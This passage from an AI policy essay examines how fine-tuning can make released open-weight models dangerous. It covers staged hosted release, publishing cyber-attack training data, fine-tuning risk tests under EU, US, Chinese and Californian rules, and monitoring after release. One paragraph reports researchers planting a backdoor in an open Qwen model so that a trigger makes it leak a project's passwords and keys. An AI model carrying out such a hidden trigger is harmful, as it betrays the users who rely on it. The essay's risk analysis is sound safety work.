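Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more access to a model than ordinary requests do, but less than full release. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, acknowledges that it allows more serious misuse than a service that only answers requests. The provider keeps control only while the trained model stays on its computers. Some methods store what a model learned in a small separate file that works only with the original weights. A customer who downloads that file could use it as soon as the developer publishes those weights.

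The company has since followed its plan. On 5 November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model that customers could at first use and fine-tune only through the company's own service. The company intended to publish the weights a week later, after outside organisations had finished their safety tests. In July, it had released the full weights of an earlier model, Inkling, on launch day and planned to release those of Inkling-Small after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

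A week is enough to finish tests already under way, but too short to see how people misuse a hosted model, and most organisations couldn't fix many flaws in that time. Announcing a date also creates an expectation that the tests will go well. Such a short stage may be reasonable for a model no more dangerous than those already public, but if a model leads the open models, the wait should depend on what defenders need to do.

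Thinking Machines says its proposal isn't a complete standard. It leaves open what evidence should justify each stage, how to weigh uncertainty, what changes should stop progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. The procedure above partly answers the first two. Progress could stop if a new public dataset raises the model's fine-tuned score past the threshold. Readiness is the hardest to measure. One possible test is to let defenders use the model to look for flaws in widely used software, then record how long organisations take to install the fixes. If half the organisations are still exposed after two months, a one-week delay protects few of them.

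### Trajectories, code and specialised models

A team that trains a security model can publish its trajectories, the code that generated them, or the trained weights, and should decide on each separately. The code saves an adversary some engineering, but they still have to pay for training and for a teacher model to produce the data. Publishing the trajectories also saves them the cost of the teacher. With the trained weights, they need only a computer that can run the model.

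Training data can also remain dangerous longer than any one model. Cyber-Zero's trajectories raised the overall scores of all eight models that Zhuo and colleagues trained on them, and anyone with the data could train stronger models on it that didn't exist when its makers tested it. A reviewer should therefore measure what a dataset adds to the strongest model people can download, even if its makers used a smaller one. Publishing a dataset also affects other developers' releases, because a dataset that adds eight points to the model in the worked example would use up that model's whole margin.

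Zhuo and colleagues published Cyber-Zero's code. They present the method as a way to "democratize the development of state-of-the-art cybersecurity agents", which could help small companies and universities that can't afford the leading closed models. Openness also lets others check the work. For instance, the simulated terminal's false output was discovered in a trajectory the researchers published as an example.

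These arguments are stronger for releasing the code, some examples and the results than for releasing a full dataset of attacks. Outsiders can judge a method from a sample of trajectories and an account of the checks, and vetted researchers can examine the rest. The stakes were also lower in 2025, because the trained model still failed most university and professional challenges. The same code might produce much better data with a 2026 teacher model, so anyone deciding whether to publish code should consider the better models people may later use with it.

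OpenAI published its method and results for gpt-oss but withheld the weights it had fine-tuned to measure the danger. Publishing them would have spared adversaries the effort OpenAI was trying to estimate. A capable team could still repeat the training from the public weights, but OpenAI didn't give the result to people who lack the skill or money to do that.

The first author of Cyber-Zero also co-wrote *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks*, which recommends much tighter control. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders have to build agents that can attack, because criminals will build them anyway. They would test every version and assign it to a release tier based on its skill. The agents would work only in isolated copies of real systems, with every action logged. Their findings would help train separate agents to detect and repair flaws, and organisations could release those separate agents.

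This would let defenders learn from attacks without releasing the agent that carried them out. The defensive agents, which Zhuo and colleagues describe as safe to release, are less certain to be safe once their weights are public. They note that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training at low cost. Repairing flaws and exploiting them take overlapping skills, and someone could teach the agent the remaining skills by training it on attack trajectories. A defensive model therefore needs the same fine-tuning test as any other model before anyone publishes its weights.

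### What the rules require

None of the rules below clearly requires a developer to test how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model before releasing its weights. Some require risk assessments that would be poor without this test, and others call for the test but apply only to companies that have agreed to follow them.

| Rule | Force | What it means for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Providers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks, but can choose how |
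| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories add a safety margin to their risk levels and use safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | The Commission's interpretation of the Act | Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if this uses more than a third of the original training computation |
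| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Binding on developers of the largest models | Those with high revenue must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding on large developers | Similar duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The company's own commitment | Tests should match the access outsiders will have, which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |
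| US federal testing programme, August 2026 | Voluntary | Leaves out open-weight models |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding on services offered to the public in mainland China | Cover the service, with no fine-tuning test for weights that people download |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Warns that flaws in open models spread to models built on them |

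Under the one-third rule in the European guidelines, someone who modified the larger gpt-oss model would take on these duties as a provider only if they used about 700,000 processor-hours, a third of the 2.1 million used to train it. That would take nearly four months on 256 similar processors, whereas the adversary with $36 had eight hours. Almost anyone who adds dangerous skill by fine-tuning on synthetic data will stay far below the limit, so the rules for model providers are likely to require only the original developer's assessment.

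Some original developers fall below the limits too. The EU presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and California's law starts at $10^{26}$. Even if every processor had run at a theoretical peak of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, training gpt-oss would have taken

$$2.1\times10^{6}\times3{,}600\times10^{15}\approx7.6\times10^{24}$$

operations. The EU can also count other computation, such as that used to generate training data, and can designate smaller models as a systemic risk. On the training run alone, though, the model with the best-documented worst-case fine-tuning test was below both limits. A limit based on computation is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a small, well-trained model could become.

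Under California's law, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to follow its own published framework. A company that voluntarily includes a fine-tuning test in its framework may therefore be legally required to run it for every model the law covers. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company can't violate its framework by skipping a test the framework never mentions, and this is an argument for a common minimum.

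The US federal programme has moved the other way. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary government tests for advanced models. On 4 August officials told the leading companies that the tests wouldn't cover open-weight models, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the government hasn't published the programme's rules.

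*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account of American reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills would be candidates for testing, and that companies and the White House might disagree about which ones qualify. Open models could face a review later if their capabilities improve sharply.

For an open-weight model, "later" may mean after people have downloaded it. Exempting open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a test missed something but cannot recall downloaded weights. Government testers can still examine open models outside the programme, as American and British bodies did with Kimi K3, but they can finish before release only if the developer cooperates.

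Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, opposes binding rules because he thinks any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. This objection is fair for a law that names particular tests or datasets, but a law could instead require developers to test with the best fine-tuning methods available to the adversary at the time, and an expert body could update the details. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on making tests permanent for the most advanced American models.

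### What a developer can do after release

After releasing the weights, the developer can keep measuring how much capability fine-tuning adds. It already has the test and the training code, so repeating the measurement takes less work than the first attempt. A yearly test would be too slow if a much better open teacher model or dataset came out in the meantime, so such releases should also prompt a new test. In the worked example, the developer allowed eight points for later progress. If a new dataset raises the fine-tuned score from 38% to 47%, the nine-point gain exceeds that allowance, and the developer knows that the margin was too small.

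Developers should also monitor versions of their models that other people have modified. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations that use open-weight models to watch for new variants, changes to the sites that distribute them, and new kinds of misuse. A developer is well placed to do the same for its own model, and should test the capabilities of popular security versions as well as those whose names indicate that refusals have been removed. Altered versions can be seriously misused. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

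Tracing a modified model back to its source is difficult when people in several countries have changed it in turn. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights or compare two models for signs of common origin. A determined person can defeat these methods, but the UK AI Security Institute says they can still help investigators, as fingerprints do even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these methods. Digital signatures instead let users confirm that a file is the one its developer published.

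Altered versions can also harm the people who use them. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. When a certain trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. A defender who downloads an unofficial security model could therefore give an attacker access to their systems.

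If new tests show that a released model has become more dangerous, defenders need to know what kind of attack it can now carry out. The developer should tell the affected software makers and government security bodies first, because attackers will read a public warning too. The developer can also offer a safer replacement, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests can make a harmful model obsolete sooner, at least among ordinary users who want the newest version.

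A developer has full control only over models it hasn't yet released. If fine-tuning added more dangerous capability to the last model than the margin allowed for, the next model needs a larger margin. A developer that had planned to publish the next model's weights may have to offer hosted access instead until defenders catch up.
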